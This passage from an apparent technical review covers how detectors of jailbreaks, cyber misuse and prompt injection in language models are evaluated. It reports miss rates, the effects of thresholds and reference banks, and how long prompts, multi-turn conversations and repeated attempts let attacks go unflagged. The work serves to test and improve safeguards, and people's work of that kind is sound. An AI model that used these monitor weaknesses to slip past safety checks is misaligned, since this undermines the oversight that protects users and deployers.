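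In a text test, the tester should identify the request behind each prompt, just as they would identify the original image in an image test. They can then resample requests in the paired bootstrap and count the requests for which the detector flagged every successful attack.

### Thresholds and real users

The detection rates above depend on a threshold set with real users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, to give a 5% false-alarm rate. They then ran the detectors on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, where MTK's false-alarm rate was 11.6% on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 pairings of detector and model.

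A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better. With the threshold set on Dolly, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2. Setting it on ToxicChat instead reduced false alarms to 5.4% and detection to 57%. The same change reduced GradSafe's average detection rate on Mistral from 75% to 35%.

The excess false alarms occur because Dolly prompts score lower than real ones. The small number of Dolly prompts doesn't explain the excess, since equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK lower false-alarm rates. MTK and the linear probe had also used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so new Dolly prompts probably resembled those examples especially closely.

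A detector can also raise fewer false alarms in deployment than on the data used to set its threshold. Alfano and colleagues built the Iris Cyber Probe (ICP), which uses the internal activations of the language model Beam to detect misuse in cyberattacks. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, it flagged only 0.56%. A coding service that could tolerate a higher rate could lower the threshold and catch more attacks. In both cases, the deployer needs a sample of its own traffic, checked for attacks that would distort the threshold.

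### Sensitivity to reference data

MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. At each layer of the language model, it sorts the examples by their distance from the new prompt and calculates the average rank of the k nearest harmless ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ,

where mⱼ is the number of malicious examples ranked ahead of the j-th nearest harmless one. Suppose k = 3 and the six nearest examples are, in order, harmless, malicious, harmless, malicious, malicious and harmless. The harmless ones rank first, third and sixth, so r is 3.33. MTK then applies an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, to flag prompts whose values of r across the layers are unusual for harmless text.

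An unusual prompt is not necessarily close to malicious examples. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious examples ahead of their harmless neighbours than harmless prompts did. Detecting SAA prompts can therefore depend on small details of the bank, which would help explain the swings in SAA detection on Mistral described earlier. The mean AUROC changed relatively little across complete rebuilds of the detector.

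Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether particular examples caused such changes by replacing 200 malicious examples with prompts that resembled SAA but were not in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold each time. The table gives detection rates averaged over three banks.

| Model | SAA, control | SAA, SAA-like examples | Other eleven families, control | Other eleven families, SAA-like examples |
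|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the new examples raised SAA detection from 0.2% to 100% but lowered detection of the other families by an average of 6 points. The mean over all twelve families still rose from 72% to 75%, so many deployers would accept that trade-off. On Llama-2, detection of the other families didn't fall relative to the control. On Mistral, the new examples didn't improve SAA detection and eliminated most of the detection of the other families. A deployer who adds examples of one attack therefore has to retest every family.

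A few faulty examples in the bank can change a detector's AUROC. The Llama-2 bank contained three malicious examples with formatting errors, and these often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 draws of the bank, SAA's AUROC tended to rise with the number of faulty examples (a rank correlation of 0.83), and replacing them with ordinary malicious examples lowered the AUROC. The faulty examples contributed little to the low detection rate at the 5% threshold, but a tester comparing AUROCs could have mistaken their effect for a property of the detector.

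All the study's attacks are fixed, so its detection rates are probably optimistic for attackers who know about the detector. It counts attack prompts whether or not they would have worked, so its results can't be converted into undetected success rates. Automated judges may not solve that problem, because in a manual check of 40 replies that one judge had marked as harmful, only 3 contained harmful content that someone could act on. Some families are small, and the smallest has 19 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 10 points. Tehabsim and colleagues also had to adapt GradSafe for three of the models and HiddenDetect for all four, so the comparison between detectors is less reliable than the comparison between families.

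### Detection over many attempts

Alfano and colleagues took recordings of an automated attacker's attacks on Beam, which covered 88 harmful behaviours, and replayed only the successful attacks with ICP switched on. Their results show the effect of repeated attempts.

| | Without ICP | With ICP |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed unflagged | 8.27% | 0.56% |
| Behaviours with at least one unflagged success | 77 of 88 | 16 of 88 |

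ICP flagged 93% of the successful attempts, but it flagged every successful attempt for only 61 of the 77 behaviours (79%). The 79% is the per-input worst-case figure, with behaviours as the inputs instead of images.

The average rate is also a poor estimate for any one behaviour, because all the unflagged successes came from 16 of the 88 behaviours. At the average of 0.56% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have a 43% chance of at least one unflagged success. If every behaviour received the same number of attempts, the rate for those 16 was about 3.1%, which raises that chance to 96%. A tester should therefore plot the share of behaviours with an unflagged success against the number of attempts, using the same attempts for every detector. The attacker in this test received no feedback from ICP, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

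### Length and turns

The clearest evidence that length can defeat a detector comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026). They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes had no long prompts in their training data. The researchers fixed a threshold for each probe, then tested it on short prompts, multi-turn conversations, and requests buried in very large amounts of code.

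| How the probe combines its token scores | Misses, short | Misses, several turns | Misses, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 14% | 63% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10% | 36% | 88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest scores only | 8% | 3% | 0% | 44% |
| Attention, highest average over ten tokens | 9% | 26% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9% | 29% | 1% | 1.2% |

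Averaging scores across a prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, much as a batch test can miss one altered image among 49 clean ones. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but every extra passage adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless passage had a 0.1% chance of triggering the detector, a prompt with 1,000 independent harmless passages would trigger it 63% of the time. Averaging over short stretches and then taking the highest result worked much better. Training on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

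A prompt's length, unlike an attack's norm, is known when the detector runs. A deployer could therefore set a separate threshold for prompts of over 100,000 tokens, but can't set one for L1 attacks, because nobody knows in advance which inputs those are. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, so its threshold there could be lowered somewhat. The published error rates don't show how many more attacks that would catch.

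Prompt-injection detectors have similar trouble. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on research papers, CVs, code and email threads. Two flagged every document, with or without an injection, and two others flagged none. Another, PIShield, raised no false alarms on any of the four kinds of document but missed 13% of the injections in code and 85% of those in email. Splitting documents into smaller segments reduced misses but increased false alarms, the same trade-off as in the Gemini probes.

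Long and short inputs usually differ in content as well as length. Alfano and colleagues found that ICP became less accurate as the preceding conversation grew, but they don't attribute this to length alone, and only 29 of their conversations reached 128,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of length by keeping the paper, the attack and the model the same and varying how much of the paper the model read. When the model read only the abstract, 13% of injections succeeded against PromptLocate, which removes injected text after a detector flags the document. When it read the whole paper, 45% succeeded. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, the figures were 0% and 78%. Testers of other detectors could do the same by adding harmless text to the same attack.

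### Models that also read images

Norms and budgets also apply to language models that accept images, because an attacker can jailbreak them with an altered image. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a small detector that uses 51 measurements of an image, such as its edges and fine texture. On ordinary adversarial images, its accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% against the kind of attack it had trained on and 86.17% to 99.6% against other kinds. Yang and colleagues report that the detector also worked well on jailbreak images. Smaller alterations should disturb its measurements less, so tests of such a detector need to include small budgets.

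Many image jailbreaks have no perturbation budget because the attacker composes a new picture instead of altering an old one, so the test can only be divided by attack family. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing detector, JailGuard, on three public collections of jailbreaks that combine images and text. JailGuard's AUROC was 0.47 and 0.52 on two of them, about what guessing would give, and 0.80 on the third.

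Tests of adversarial-image detectors often don't vary attack strength. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for CLIP-style models that measures how strongly an image matches a fixed set of general descriptions. The tests cover three datasets, three model versions and five attack methods, but only one L-infinity budget per dataset, either 0.03 or 0.04. After training on PGD alone, the detector had AUROCs between 90% and 99.8% against the other four methods. For PGD on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was about 99% against fixed attacks and 82% against attacks that took the detector into account. Without a second budget for each dataset, the results can't show whether a weaker attack would be harder to detect.
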